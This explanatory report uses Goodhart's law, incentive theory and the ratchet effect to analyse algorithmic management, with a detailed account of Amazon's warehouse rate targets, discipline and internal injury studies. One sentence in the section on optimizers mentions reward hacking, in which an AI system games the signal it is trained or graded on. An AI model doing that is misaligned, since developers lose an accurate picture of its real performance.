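# Algorithmic workplace management as evidence of harm from proxy objectives

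## What algorithmic management is and how a proxy objective can do harm

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's work: assigning tasks and monitoring, scoring, paying and disciplining workers. Researchers have studied it mainly on platforms such as Uber, where drivers deal with an app and seldom with a supervisor, but warehouses, call centres, shops and banks now use it too. Many of these systems optimize a number that a computer can easily record, such as items handled per hour, minutes per delivery or seconds per call. Such a number is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the outcome that matters. Critics argue that optimizing the proxy injures people and degrades the work. Judging whether they are right requires some fairly simple economics and statistics.

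The OECD brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists fifteen uses of such software, including drawing up schedules, tracking work speed, location and the tone of phone calls, setting targets, and sanctioning poor performance. Many of these tools involve no artificial intelligence. Even a program that counts scans and lists the slowest workers can count as algorithmic management. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre defines the term more narrowly. Its *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) classes gathering data on workers in order to manage them as "digital monitoring", and applies "algorithmic management" only where computer procedures coordinate the work.

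### The loop

Most of the systems follow the same loop. Software measures the work and compares the result with a target, and then the software or a manager assigns tasks or disciplines workers based on that comparison. The firm updates the target from time to time.

In a warehouse, a hand scanner logs each item a worker handles. Software uses the log to calculate the worker's actual rate, in items per hour, and compares it with the expected rate, which is the target. The log also shows pauses, and if the system has no accepted reason recorded for a pause, those minutes count as time off task. A worker who falls short may be warned, moved to a different station or eventually dismissed. Some weeks later, the firm reviews what its workers achieved and may change the expected rate.

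A call centre can run the same loop on average handle time, the mean time an agent spends per call, including hold time and follow-up work. Ride-hailing platforms steer drivers partly through prices. Surge pricing raises fares when requests outnumber available drivers, which draws drivers to busy districts without anyone ordering them there. A platform's heaviest sanction is deactivation, which cuts off a worker's access to work by suspending or closing their account.

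People are still involved in most of these systems. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of ethnographic research among Amazon warehouse workers, including 16 interviews. It describes discrepancies between the labour the system tracked and the labour people had actually done, which humans had to sort out. The Joint Research Centre's *The Algorithmic Management of work and its implications in different contexts* calls full automation of management impossible in regular workplaces. But human involvement is a weak safeguard if the person mostly acts on the system's score. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), reports that most current applications assist managers rather than replace them, but still often make work more intense.

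### How common it is

An OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries found that 90% of those in the United States reported that their firm had adopted at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average was 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% of managers in Japan reported the same.

One tool out of fifteen is a low threshold, and the OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition, which includes software that collects data on workers without processing it. The tools that can hurt workers most are less common. In the four European countries, 69% of firms had tools for instruction but only 35% had tools for evaluation. Across all six countries, 14% used software to sanction poor performance and 23% used it to reward good performance. The United States is again the outlier, with more than three-quarters of its managers reporting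 ten or more of the fifteen tools.

The numbers are lower in surveys of workers. The Joint Research Centre found that software automatically sets the schedules of 24% of EU workers and allocates the tasks of 21%. In other surveys compared by EPRS, the figure is 42.3% of EU workers in one, 51.3% in another, and 14.5% of firms in a third. The results differ partly because the questions are worded differently and partly because some surveys count workers while others count firms, and a firm that uses one tool on one team counts as an adopter. Some workers also probably do not know that a program drew up their roster. So most large employers in the United States probably use some algorithmic management, but the surveys do not show that software manages most workers.

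Algorithmic management is more common in the sectors with the best-documented cases. The Foundation for European Progressive Studies and Nordic think tanks surveyed over 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland for the foundation's report *Computer in command* (2024). In sectors like warehousing and telemarketing, 76% of respondents had experienced at least one form of algorithmic management. They reported less autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, three-quarters of respondents who work through online platforms reported constant time tracking. These surveys show that the practices and the complaints occur together, but they cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of a job that was already hard and closely supervised.

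### Why firms use proxies

A warehouse operator wants orders that arrive complete and undamaged, at low cost, from a workforce that can still do the job next year. Much of this becomes visible only months later, and some of it nobody can trace to one worker. Scanner data, however, arrives every few seconds and identifies the worker. In a call centre, first-contact resolution, the share of customers who get their problem solved without a second contact, is closer to the purpose of the business than call length is. But the firm must wait days to see who calls back, and its records don't distinguish customers who gave up from those who were satisfied.

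Measurement also has benefits. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought the tools improved their own decisions, and the OECD's fuller working paper, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, mentions greater consistency and objectivity as a possible gain. A supervisor's unaided impression of who works hard is also a proxy, and often a worse one. Still, nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them, and 27% saw inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health. These managers have little reason to exaggerate the faults of their own firm's systems.

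### Goodhart's law

This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) points out. Goodhart made a narrower claim in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a regularity seen in past statistics tends to break down when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* stresses that he was not arguing against having targets.

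Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways such a correlation can fail. All four are easy to illustrate with workplace examples, though the examples here are hypothetical.

- Regressional: the proxy contains noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. Some of the fastest couriers this week simply drew short routes. No imperfect measure escapes this.
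- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the edge. Between 80 and 100 items an hour, the faster workers may be the more skilled ones. At 150, everyone who keeps up may be skipping steps.
- Causal: the manager intervenes on the number and leaves its cause alone. Good agents may have short calls because they understand the product, but cutting every call off at six minutes teaches nobody the product.
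- Adversarial: somebody with different aims responds to the measure. An agent who hangs up on a difficult caller lowers the average handle time.

Hanging up is an example of gaming, which means raising a score without producing what the score was meant to measure.

More pressure on a proxy does not always do damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ (xi) is the gap between measure and goal. Picking the options with the highest M favors both high G and high ξ, and which it favors more depends on how often very large gaps occur. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers fades extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter, and the measure stays useful for most practical purposes. If very large gaps are common enough, and the distribution of gaps has a thicker tail than that of the goal, the correlation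 among the top scorers turns negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimizing the measure is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.

Their rule of thumb for the thick-tailed case is that with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, which is higher than most personnel departments achieve, one should not select more narrowly than the top 49%. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of at least 0.99995.

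*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a "benign" case, in which the goal and the gap between the measure and the goal both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the gap. Among top scorers, the correlation between the measure and the goal falls to zero, but the expected value of the goal keeps rising as the measure rises. A firm could therefore be right to keep using a metric that no longer distinguishes its best workers from one another.

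A courier who runs a red light to deliver on time usually harms no one, but very occasionally someone dies. Rare, enormous losses like this, which delivery times don't reflect, suggest that the workplace may fit the thick-tailed case. But Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring such tails in real applications among the work still to be done, and the theory alone isn't enough to determine whether a given warehouse or delivery platform is in the dangerous region.

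### The multitask model

Goodhart's law describes what happens to a statistic, and economists have a complementary account of what happens to the worker. The standard version is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Earlier theorists had treated a job as one task and asked how strongly to reward it. Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In their model, incentive pay affects how workers divide their attention among tasks as well as how hard they work. If an employer rewards the volume of output, workers may let quality slip. If the employer protects quality by other means, they may neglect the machines.

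A simplified example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. A worker chooses an amount of measured speed, e1, and an amount of unmeasured care, e2, to maximize

b·e1 + a·e2 − (e1² + e2² + 2c·e1·e2)/2

Here b is the strength of the incentive for speed, and a is what care is worth to the worker, whether out of pride, conscience or a wish to avoid injury. The bracketed part is the cost of effort. The number c expresses how far the two compete: when c is positive, working faster makes it more tiring to be careful. At the best choice, the gain from a little more of each kind of effort equals its cost, so b = e1 + c·e2 and a = e2 + c·e1. Solving the two equations gives

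e1 = (b − ca)/(1 − c²) and e2 = (a − cb)/(1 − c²)

Now fix a = 1 and c = 0.5 and let the firm raise b.

| Speed incentive (b) | Speed (e1) | Care (e2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

Speed triples and care disappears, even though the worker values care as much as before. The extra speed is real and nobody has gamed the measure, so a manager who sees only the speed column has every reason to be pleased.

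Whether the firm should be pleased depends on what care is worth to it. Each extra unit of speed costs c units of care, here half a unit. If a unit of care is worth less than two units of speed, the output gained outweighs the care lost; if it is worth more, the firm is paying to make itself worse off. The same comparison sits inside Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best incentive on a measured task when the other task cannot be measured:

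α1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / [1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22)]

B1 and B2 are what a little more of each task is worth to the employer. The C terms describe how the cost of effort curves, and in the example C12/C22 equals c. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and the noise in the measurement is σ². If B2·C12/C22 exceeds B1, the best incentive for speed is negative, even though speed is valuable.

Tracking software shrinks the denominator of the formula, because a scanner that logs every item makes σ² very small. When the numerator is positive, a smaller σ² means a larger α1, so better measurement of speed justifies a stronger incentive for speed, even though care is no easier to observe. An employer who counts the full value of care will still balance the two correctly, but one who leaves out some of it, because the harm from carelessness falls on other people, will make the incentive for speed too strong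 and will strengthen it further as tracking improves.

The sign of c determines how a stronger incentive for speed affects care. If speed and care help each other, as when an orderly workstation makes a worker both quicker and safer, c is negative and the incentive raises care as well. The sign has to be established for each job, so the claim that faster work is more dangerous needs evidence as well as a model.

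Whether b is a bonus or a penalty affects how well off the worker is, but not the worker's choice of speed and care. Paying a worker one dollar for each unit of speed and docking one dollar for each unit short of a fixed target lead to the same choice, because the two schemes differ only by a constant sum. The model therefore predicts the same neglect of care in a generous workplace as in a harsh one. Raising b benefits a worker on the bonus scheme, even as care falls, but makes a worker on the penalty scheme poorer if they are below target.

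Holmstrom and Milgrom used the model mainly to explain why strong incentives are so rare. In one of their examples, a building contractor's courtesy and attention to detail are indispensable but can't be measured, and the best contract pays a fixed wage with no performance component. Besides weaker performance pay, they suggested restricting the competing activities or splitting the job so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. Employers who pay by the piece often monitor quality closely.

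The model is hard to use as an argument against algorithmic management, because an informed employer who bore all the harm would foresee the loss of care and relax the target. If harm persists, either the employer doesn't know the target is causing it, or the employer knows but doesn't bear all of it.

### The ratchet effect

In the example, the incentive stays fixed while the worker responds, but in practice the last step of the loop changes the target, often based on what workers have just shown they can do. The ratchet effect occurs when good performance against a target leads to a harder one next time. The classic case is the planned economy, where a factory that beat its plan got a bigger plan the following year. Weitzman (1979), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, modelled the enterprise's trade-off between a higher reward for doing well now and more ambitious targets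 later.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the target is 100 items an hour, the firm pays a weekly bonus of one dollar for every item per hour above it, and each week's best performance becomes the next week's target. A worker who can manage 110 and does so for four weeks earns ten dollars in the first week and nothing afterwards. A worker who stays at 100 for three weeks and goes to 110 in the fourth earns the same ten dollars with less effort. Holding back is the sensible choice, and factory studies from the 1930s onward describe workers doing it.

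Whether workers hold back output to keep their targets from rising depends on circumstances. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) observed substantial ratchet effects in an experiment without labour-market competition, and found that competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. Laboratory results may not carry over to a warehouse, but workers plausibly face a similar difficulty in holding back where a firm sets its target from the results of a large group. A worker who slows down barely affects the target and may lose their job. Restraint then requires agreement among people who may never meet, and without it the target can rise to a level that only the fastest or least careful can sustain.

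### Three optimizers, and who bears the harm

An optimizer is any person, organisation or program that searches for actions that score well on an objective. Algorithmic management involves up to three optimizers with different objectives. Accounts of "the algorithm" hurting people often do not distinguish between them.

The firm chooses what to measure, where to set the target and what happens to workers who miss it. Its objective is, roughly, profit or growth. The software may optimize something much narrower, such as the total delivery time across all couriers in a city, and it can find solutions that no dispatcher would have thought of or dared to impose. Often, though, it only counts and compares, and the optimizing happens elsewhere. The worker tries to keep the job and the income without too much strain. Sometimes workers game the measure. Warehouse workers told Cheon and Erickson of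 "tricks" for dealing with the tracking system, which the researchers interpret as part resistance and part consent. Sometimes workers divert effort, as in the worked example, where the work really does get faster but is done with less care.

Workers themselves distinguish between the firm and its software. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 gig workers in India and 21 other people involved in the industry. The workers received decisions about orders, pay and penalties through an app, but believed that human teams ultimately controlled the rules. Kumar and Narayanan treat this belief partly as a misperception, since software does handle the allocation. The workers still have a point. When a platform penalizes a rider for a delay caused by traffic, software applies the penalty, but someone at the company decided to hold riders responsible for such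 delays.

Distinguishing which people or programs are optimizing also helps avoid a loose analogy with AI. In reward hacking, an AI system games the signal that its developers train or grade it on. A simple rate-tracking system is different because people, rather than the program, respond to the score.

The harm can fall on four groups. Workers may suffer injury, exhaustion or a sudden loss of income. Customers may get a damaged parcel or a rushed answer that doesn't help them. Couriers hurrying to meet delivery times may endanger other people on the road. The firm itself may lose staff and customers and face compensation claims. Researchers can count some of these harms better than others. For US warehouses, the main measure is the recordable injury, a work injury that federal rules require an employer to log, broadly one that needs more than first aid. Because the count has consequences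 for the employer who reports it, it is open to the same distortions as any other such measure.

What a case can prove depends on who bears the harm. If a call centre shortens its calls and loses the customers it meant to keep, its metric has failed to serve its own goal, which is a clear example of Goodhart's law. But when a platform profits from shorter delivery times while riders and pedestrians are hurt in crashes, the metric may be serving the company well. Economists would call the crashes an externality, a harm that falls on someone outside the decision, and a more accurate measure of what the company wants would not prevent them. Distinguishing these two situations requires more than injury records. It requires evidence of what the firm was trying to achieve, what it knew about the side effects, and what it did with the target after it found out.

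## How Amazon's warehouses set and enforce work rates

In its US warehouses, Amazon records much of the work scan by scan and disciplines some of the slowest workers. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), written by the majority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee under its chairman, Bernie Sanders, gives a detailed public account. The staff held 135 interviews and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers. Amazon supplied 285 documents, nearly half of them training material for first-aid staff. The report therefore relies heavily on workers who came forward, and people with a grievance are more likely to do so. Amazon called the report's premise "fundamentally flawed" and said the committee had twisted information to fit a false narrative. But Amazon has described many of the same rules itself, in letters to Congress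 and in a sworn court statement, so there is little dispute about the basic rules.

### Rate, takt time and idle time

Stowers put incoming goods on shelves, pickers take them off to fill orders, and packers box them. Cheon and Erickson describe how every item, shelf, container and staff badge carries a barcode. Workers log in by scanning their badges, so each later scan has a name and a time attached. Amazon and its workers use "rate" to mean both the expected work rate and the actual one.

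Workers in warehouses with robots, where the shelves travel to the worker, gave the committee these expected rates:

| Task | Expected items or packages per hour | Workers who gave a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stowing | 220 to 350 | 7 |
| Picking | 350 to 450 | 4 |
| SmartPac packing | 500 to 600 | 4 |

SmartPac is a machine that heat-seals small packages. At 600 packages an hour, the worker loads one and presses the button every six seconds, or 5,400 times in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. Three of the four workers gave the rate as 600, and a photograph of a whiteboard confirms it for one warehouse. The figure of 450 for picking is less well supported, since it comes from one worker and the other three said 350. An internal Amazon study put the picking rate at 282 in August 2020.

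Other warehouses have much lower targets. In a letter to three members of Congress, Amazon (2020) listed picking targets of 21, 31 and 36 items an hour at its site in Fall River, Massachusetts, depending on the type of picking. Hourly rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the job and the warehouse.

At Amazon, takt time is the number of seconds between one scan and the next. In manufacturing, where the term comes from, it means the pace needed to keep up with customer demand. On a tour of a Maryland warehouse, the committee's staff saw workstation timers that restarted at zero with every scan. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over a shift, and another had to average seven or less. A packer near St. Louis had a card that split her job into timed steps. It allowed her 37 seconds to tape a box, fetch and scan the order, add padding, close and label the box, and put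 it on the line, whether the order had one item or thirty.

The worker with the 13-second target said his average included time spent stretching, using the restroom or dealing with a broken machine. A worker who loses ten minutes of an hour has to scan about every 11 seconds for the other fifty to keep a 13-second average. Official breaks can have the same effect. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said that a 15-minute break counted against the rate and had to be made up later in the day.

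The third measure is time off task. *Declaration of Alexsis Stephens* (2020), a sworn statement by an Amazon human-resources director, describes the rule that year. Software added up every gap of more than five minutes between scans, excluding lunch and paid breaks. A manager could excuse other gaps, such as those caused by a workstation fault. A worker risked discipline only if their total exceeded 30 minutes in a shift and nobody else in the same type of job had a higher total.

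Amazon has since changed the definitions. It told the committee in 2024 that it logs time off task only for workers with more than an hour of "unknown idle time" in a shift, meaning time when a worker is inactive or logged off without a valid reason. But managers can discipline workers for well under an hour of unknown idle time.

An Amazon record shows one such case, apparently from its warehouse in DuPont, Washington. On 22 December 2023, software recorded 48 minutes of unknown idle time for a worker there between 7:30 and 12:10. The worker explained that they had needed the restroom several times. The manager excused only the 14 minutes spent walking there and back, noted that the restroom had been open, and gave the worker a first written warning for the other 34. Stephens had stated in 2020 that managers knew not to discipline anyone for restroom time. The record comes from Amazon's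 own files, so there is little reason to doubt that this happened, but a single case cannot show how common it is.

Workers can lose their jobs for idle time, which Amazon calls "time off task". Amazon reported that in 2020, up to 21 October, it dismissed 25 workers at Fall River for time off task and two for missing rate targets, out of about 3,800 people it employed there that year. The gap is partly because Amazon had suspended discipline for slow rates for more than half of that period.

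Managers can follow all this during the shift. One worker said the manager's screen shows a bar for each person, which is grey during normal work and blue during time off task. Another worker gave the committee a spreadsheet of one day's data for one site, including each worker's units per hour and percentage of time on task. Its summary page compares the site's averages with goals from Amazon's corporate systems. References in the file indicate that managers at more than 60 facilities use it.

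### The slowest five percent

According to Stephens, Amazon set the target rate for each job at the 25th percentile of workers' rates over the previous five weeks, a speed that three-quarters of the workers already reached. It reset the target at least once a quarter, and sometimes weekly in busy periods.

Software picked out the slowest 5% of workers and drafted warnings for them, so missing the target did not in itself lead to a warning. Managers reviewed the drafts every week and, Stephens said, often exempted people. Before giving a warning, a manager had to ask the worker what had gone wrong.

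Amazon suspended this process on 18 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, so that workers could take time for cleaning and distancing. It resumed the process on 7 October with the threshold lowered to the slowest 3%, and later returned to 5%, as it confirmed to the Senate HELP Committee in September 2024. Amazon also told the committee that the process covers only a minority of warehouse workers, entry-level staff with at least 160 hours' experience. Repeated warnings lead to dismissal, but Amazon said that very few workers lose their jobs through the process.

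Amazon documents from 2020 also set a minimum condition for warnings. The software proposed one only if a worker in the slowest group was at or below half the expected rate. If the expected rate was 300, it would not propose a warning for someone working at 160, even if they were the slowest person in the building. The rule is much harsher without this condition, and the committee could not find out whether it still applies.

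Some workers' accounts are hard to reconcile with this condition. Carrie Stone, who worked at a warehouse in Moreno Valley, California, said she was written up for missing her rate by 1%, without having known the day's target (CalMatters, 2024). One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said a manager would treat 99.6% of the rate as underperformance unless there was an excuse. The condition may have lapsed, or managers may be pressuring workers whom the software would not flag. Stone's 1% could also be her distance from the percentile cut-off.

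A percentile rule has no fixed safe speed. In a group of 200 workers, the slowest 5% is always ten people, and if all 200 become a tenth faster, it is probably the same ten. If one of them speeds up enough to leave the group, someone else drops into it. Workers can't be sure during the week what speed will be enough, because that depends on how fast their colleagues work. At one warehouse, a self-service kiosk showed workers their units per hour for each shift but their percentile only on Thursdays.

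The half-rate condition provides a safe speed, but only until Amazon resets the expected rate, which also depends on how fast workers have been going. The target can therefore ratchet upward, but only if workers are worried enough to stay well above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rates are spread evenly between 200 and 300, so the target is 225. If everyone below 225 speeds up to 225 and nobody else changes, the next target is still 225. If they instead keep a margin of ten, so that everyone below 235 speeds up to 235, the next target is 235, and if they keep the same margin again, the one after that is 245.

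Amazon also lowers targets. In 2019, packers at Fall River told the general manager that their targets were too high for the size of the products they were getting. Amazon checked the data, agreed, and lowered the targets. But when the members of Congress asked whether the site's safety review board had ever recommended or considered lower targets to reduce injuries, Amazon said no, and that this had not been necessary given the adjustments it already made.

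Amazon defends comparing workers with their colleagues as fairer than setting a fixed quota. On a web page about employee safety, it argues that looking at the whole site's performance insulates workers from things they can't control, such as seasonal changes or a different mix of goods. The comparison does protect workers when heavier products slow everyone down, because the ranking barely changes, whereas most workers would miss a fixed quota. But it doesn't protect a worker when only their own conveyor belt stops.

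After California fined Amazon for not disclosing its quotas to workers, a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) and other outlets, "The truth is, we don't have fixed quotas." Amazon has appealed the fine. The statement is literally accurate, because the targets change. But in 2023 Amazon said that it did not require employees to meet specific speeds or targets at all. The Senate HELP Committee calls that claim false, and it is hard to reconcile with Amazon's own 2020 letter, which lists numerical targets for each job and says that continued underperformance may lead to termination. In Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Fights States on Defining Quotas in Warehouse Safety Laws* (2024), the company described flexible expectations that also take tenure and safety into account. California's labor commissioner, quoted by SHRM, said that Amazon's practice of comparing workers with their peers was exactly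 the kind of system the state's quota law was meant to prevent.

### Managers, audits and games

A manager decides whether a proposed warning goes ahead, so what Amazon expects of its managers affects how rates are enforced. The Senate HELP Committee found that in at least several warehouses, Amazon requires its most junior managers to audit the slowest workers on every shift. A program called Apollo lists the day's audits. For a stower, the manager asks what rate and takt time the worker had on the last shift, what today's goal is and what the current rate is. In one audit, the expected answers were a rate of 250 items an hour and a takt time of 12 seconds. At 12 seconds between scans, 250 items take fifty minutes, which leaves ten minutes of slack an hour, but only if takt time excludes pauses. In an audit for another job, the manager checks whether the worker takes less than a second to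 read the screen and identify the number of items.

Amazon also checks up on the managers. One manager told the committee that her superiors would blame weak results on audits she had not done. Another said that her managers confronted her if she skipped audits, and described dealing with the "bottom performers" as one of the day's "non-negotiables". When a site misses its daily productivity goals, its managers have to explain the shortfall to site and regional leaders.

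This also gives managers a number to game. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said that managers protect their throughput per hour, which is total volume divided by total hours, by editing the hours logged for individual workers. Removing hours raises the figure even if workers move no more packages.

When Amazon suspended the rate rule in 2020, an internal team noticed that managers were writing up more workers for behaviour, attendance and safety. The committee suggests that this reflects a general focus on discipline, though new pandemic rules may also have given managers more offences to write up.

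Amazon is now also automating decisions about where warehouse staff work. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Business Insider, describes a tool that rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed spots to busier ones. Amazon says that managers remain in charge. A month later, Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reported that managers had repeatedly overridden, disabled or dodged such tools, complaining that the software overreacted to brief slowdowns and missed what was happening on the floor. Internal plans made "hard enforcement" a goal for 2026. The tools assign people to stations and do not discipline anyone, but Amazon plans to restrict managers' freedom to overrule them, and a manager's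 freedom to overrule software is the main protection the company points to in its discipline process.

Some of the pressure to work fast comes from computer games at many workstations. Workers advance by completing tasks faster and are ranked against others on the same floor, in the same building and around the country. The managers' audit program includes a check that the game is on and a statement that workers who play see a 20% rise in productivity over time compared with those who don't. This figure may overstate the games' effect, since people who like to work fast are probably more willing to play. One worker told the committee that the games broke up the monotony but had also taken a serious toll on her body.

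Warehouses have also run contests and "power hours", with prizes such as vending-machine coins or extra unpaid time off. Amazon's policy on gifts forbids prizes for working faster. One worker said their site had stopped the contests, but notices that workers posted online show other sites still running them in 2024.

Beyond such prizes, the committee found no bonuses or promotions for high rates. In the multitask model's terms, the incentive for speed is almost entirely a penalty. Amazon also counts each worker's errors and can discipline those who make too many, so accuracy is a second measured task. Neither measure captures how a worker bends, twists and lifts. Amazon says that it trains people to slow down if they cannot work safely, and it employs safety coaches. Several workers told the committee that when managers came over to discuss their performance, they talked about speed.

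### How workers respond

Cheon and Erickson studied the same system from the workers' side. From September 2020, Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers, two on Reddit and one on Discord, and recruited the study's 16 interviewees there. They worked at 16 warehouses in 12 states, most were in their twenties, and none was a manager. Many others declined to talk, often citing non-disclosure agreements. People who discuss their jobs online probably know more ways around the system than most of their colleagues, so the study is good evidence of what some workers do but provides little evidence of how many do it.

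The interviewees distinguished "direct" labour (receiving, stowing, picking and packing), which produces scans, from "indirect" labour (restocking stations, clearing away empty containers and training new colleagues), which someone has to enter by hand. Until then, a worker who spends the morning training colleagues looks idle in the data. Scanners also log people out without warning, and one worker said that when a conveyor stopped, the delay was recorded as her own missed times. Workers then have to explain the gap to a manager, which one worker called "bridging" dead time. Some thought being on good terms with the manager helped keep their records accurate.

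Others described "tricks" for raising the rate or gaining a few minutes' rest.

- Cherry-picking: a picker whose next items are far apart logs out and waits five minutes, until the system gives the route to someone else. The picker then logs in again and hopes for a better one.
- Virtual picking: a picker with a mobile printer prints the barcodes for items and their locations and scans them all on the spot, without walking to each shelf.
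- Batch stowing: a stower with ten copies of a book scans one copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then puts all ten away together. The recorded takt time drops.
- Covering for a friend: a worker who needs the restroom asks a neighbour to come over after two or three minutes and stow one item, so that no time off task appears.

Batch stowing may simply be a better way to do the job, provided that the worker counts correctly. Cherry-picking, however, is gaming in the strict sense, because the warehouse gains nothing and a colleague gets the slow route. If the rule compares workers with one another, the colleague's lower rate also benefits the worker who passed the route on.

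Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks using the work of Michael Burawoy, a sociologist who worked in a factory in the 1970s. The machine operators there made a game of beating their quotas, which relieved their boredom and also got them to work harder for the company willingly. Cheon and Erickson find three forms of resistance among Amazon's workers. In "active consenting-resistance", workers accept the goal of a high rate or a clean record and exploit flaws in the tracking to reach it, as in the four tricks above. In "passive consenting-resistance", they quietly break a rule while keeping their rate up, for example by sitting on a case of water at a workstation where breaks are forbidden. In "non-consenting resistance", they refuse to take part in the game, for instance by hiding in the restroom or clocking in from elsewhere with a fake GPS location.

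Cheon and Erickson use "consent" to mean that nobody has to use the tricks, and that those who do accept the system's goals while they play. The word is debatable, since workers may lose their jobs if they fall behind. Cheon and Erickson found little organized resistance, and suggest that the individual scoring and Amazon's opposition to unions may both have contributed. They also doubt that the company will bother to stop the tricks, most of which keep productivity high.

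Gaming probably explains only a small part of the rates in Amazon's warehouses, since workers also have to lift and place nearly every item they scan. But if Amazon still sets its targets from logged rates, a trick that inflates those rates can also raise the target for everyone else in the same job, including workers who never use tricks.

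## Amazon's internal studies of speed and injury

Amazon's analysts studied whether working faster injures its warehouse workers, and disagreed. Their papers became public because Washington State cited the company for unsafe working conditions and Amazon appealed. An Amazon employee mentioned two projects, Soteria and Elderwand, in testimony for that appeal, and the Senate HELP Committee then asked for the related exhibits by name. Of the 285 documents Amazon gave the committee, only eight were internal papers on speed and injury. Amazon supplied no emails or messages about them, and the committee never received the first Soteria paper. The committee's *Appendix C* reproduces the papers it did receive. They support much of the committee's account of how Amazon made its decisions, but their evidence that speed causes injuries is weaker than the committee suggests.

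### The fall in injuries in early 2020

From mid-March 2020, the total injury rate in Amazon's North American warehouses ran about 40% below its level in the same weeks of 2019. This rate counts every reported injury, including those that need only first aid. The recordable injury rate also fell, from 7.2 per 200,000 hours worked in the first 11 weeks of 2020 to 5.4 over the next 29 weeks. (A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year.)

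Amazon set up Project Soteria to find out why this had happened and how to keep injuries low. Two Ohio State University professors who specialize in musculoskeletal disorders (damage to muscles, tendons and joints) worked with Amazon's statisticians and safety staff. The team had 28 weeks of data on 422,895 workers, with 42 variables including workers' ages, the weight they lifted, the number of orders and the local spread of Covid-19.

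Amazon had made many changes at once. In early March, it stopped monitoring rates and allowed unlimited unpaid time off until the end of April. Later in March, it paused discipline for slow work and for errors. It also raised pay, spaced workers apart, hired heavily, and closed its first-aid offices, sending medical staff to workstations instead. Using a regression, the team ranked unlimited leave as the policy that had reduced injuries most, followed by mobile first aid and the pause in discipline. The team estimated that if Amazon had introduced unlimited leave and paused discipline a week before the first of these changes, the probability of injury that week would have been 42% lower.

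That estimate is probably too high. Injuries also fell by about 20% at a separate group of Amazon sites, where workers could not be dismissed under attendance or rate policies. If the pandemic alone would have caused the same fall at the warehouses, they would have had 80 injuries for every 100 in 2019 without the new policies. With the policies they had 60, a quarter fewer. That reduction also includes the effect of moving first aid to the workstations, which the team thought had discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries. In an Amazon survey, 73% of workers who had not used the mobile first-aid service saw benefits in a more private setting.

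The workforce also became younger. The share of workers aged 18 to 24 rose from 23% early in the year to about 32%, and younger workers tend to report fewer injuries. Lower stock levels left more room in the storage bins, which made stowing and picking less strenuous. The team acknowledged that many of its variables moved together, which made its estimates unstable, and it proposed a randomized trial. Injury rates rose again just after unlimited unpaid leave ended, while discipline for slow work was still suspended, which offers some support for the team's view of unpaid leave.

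### Write-ups and time off

The team also compared workers in robotic warehouses who had received written warnings with those who had not. The chance of injury was 0.51% for workers without a warning, 1.02% after a first warning for slow work, and 1.2% after a second or final one.

Warned workers may be injured more often because they rush. Many workers told the committee that fear of discipline made them work faster and less safely. But the chance of injury was also 1.1% for workers warned about errors, and those warnings should encourage slower work. The team therefore suspected that stress and fear of dismissal, rather than speed, raised the risk. An injury could also lead to the warning, since a worker with a sore back may slow down, get warned, and only then report the injury.

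Soteria did find more direct links between speed and injury. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the factors most strongly correlated with injury included the number of items a worker handled per hour, the number of orders at the site and the total weight lifted. The team made causal claims only about the effects of the policies.

Its best-known finding is that, for a typical full-time worker, every 15 extra hours of flextime was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of reporting an injury. Flextime was the study's term for the sum of a worker's remaining unpaid leave, paid leave and vacation. The likelihood was about 1% with no flextime and a little over 0.85% with five hours of each kind.

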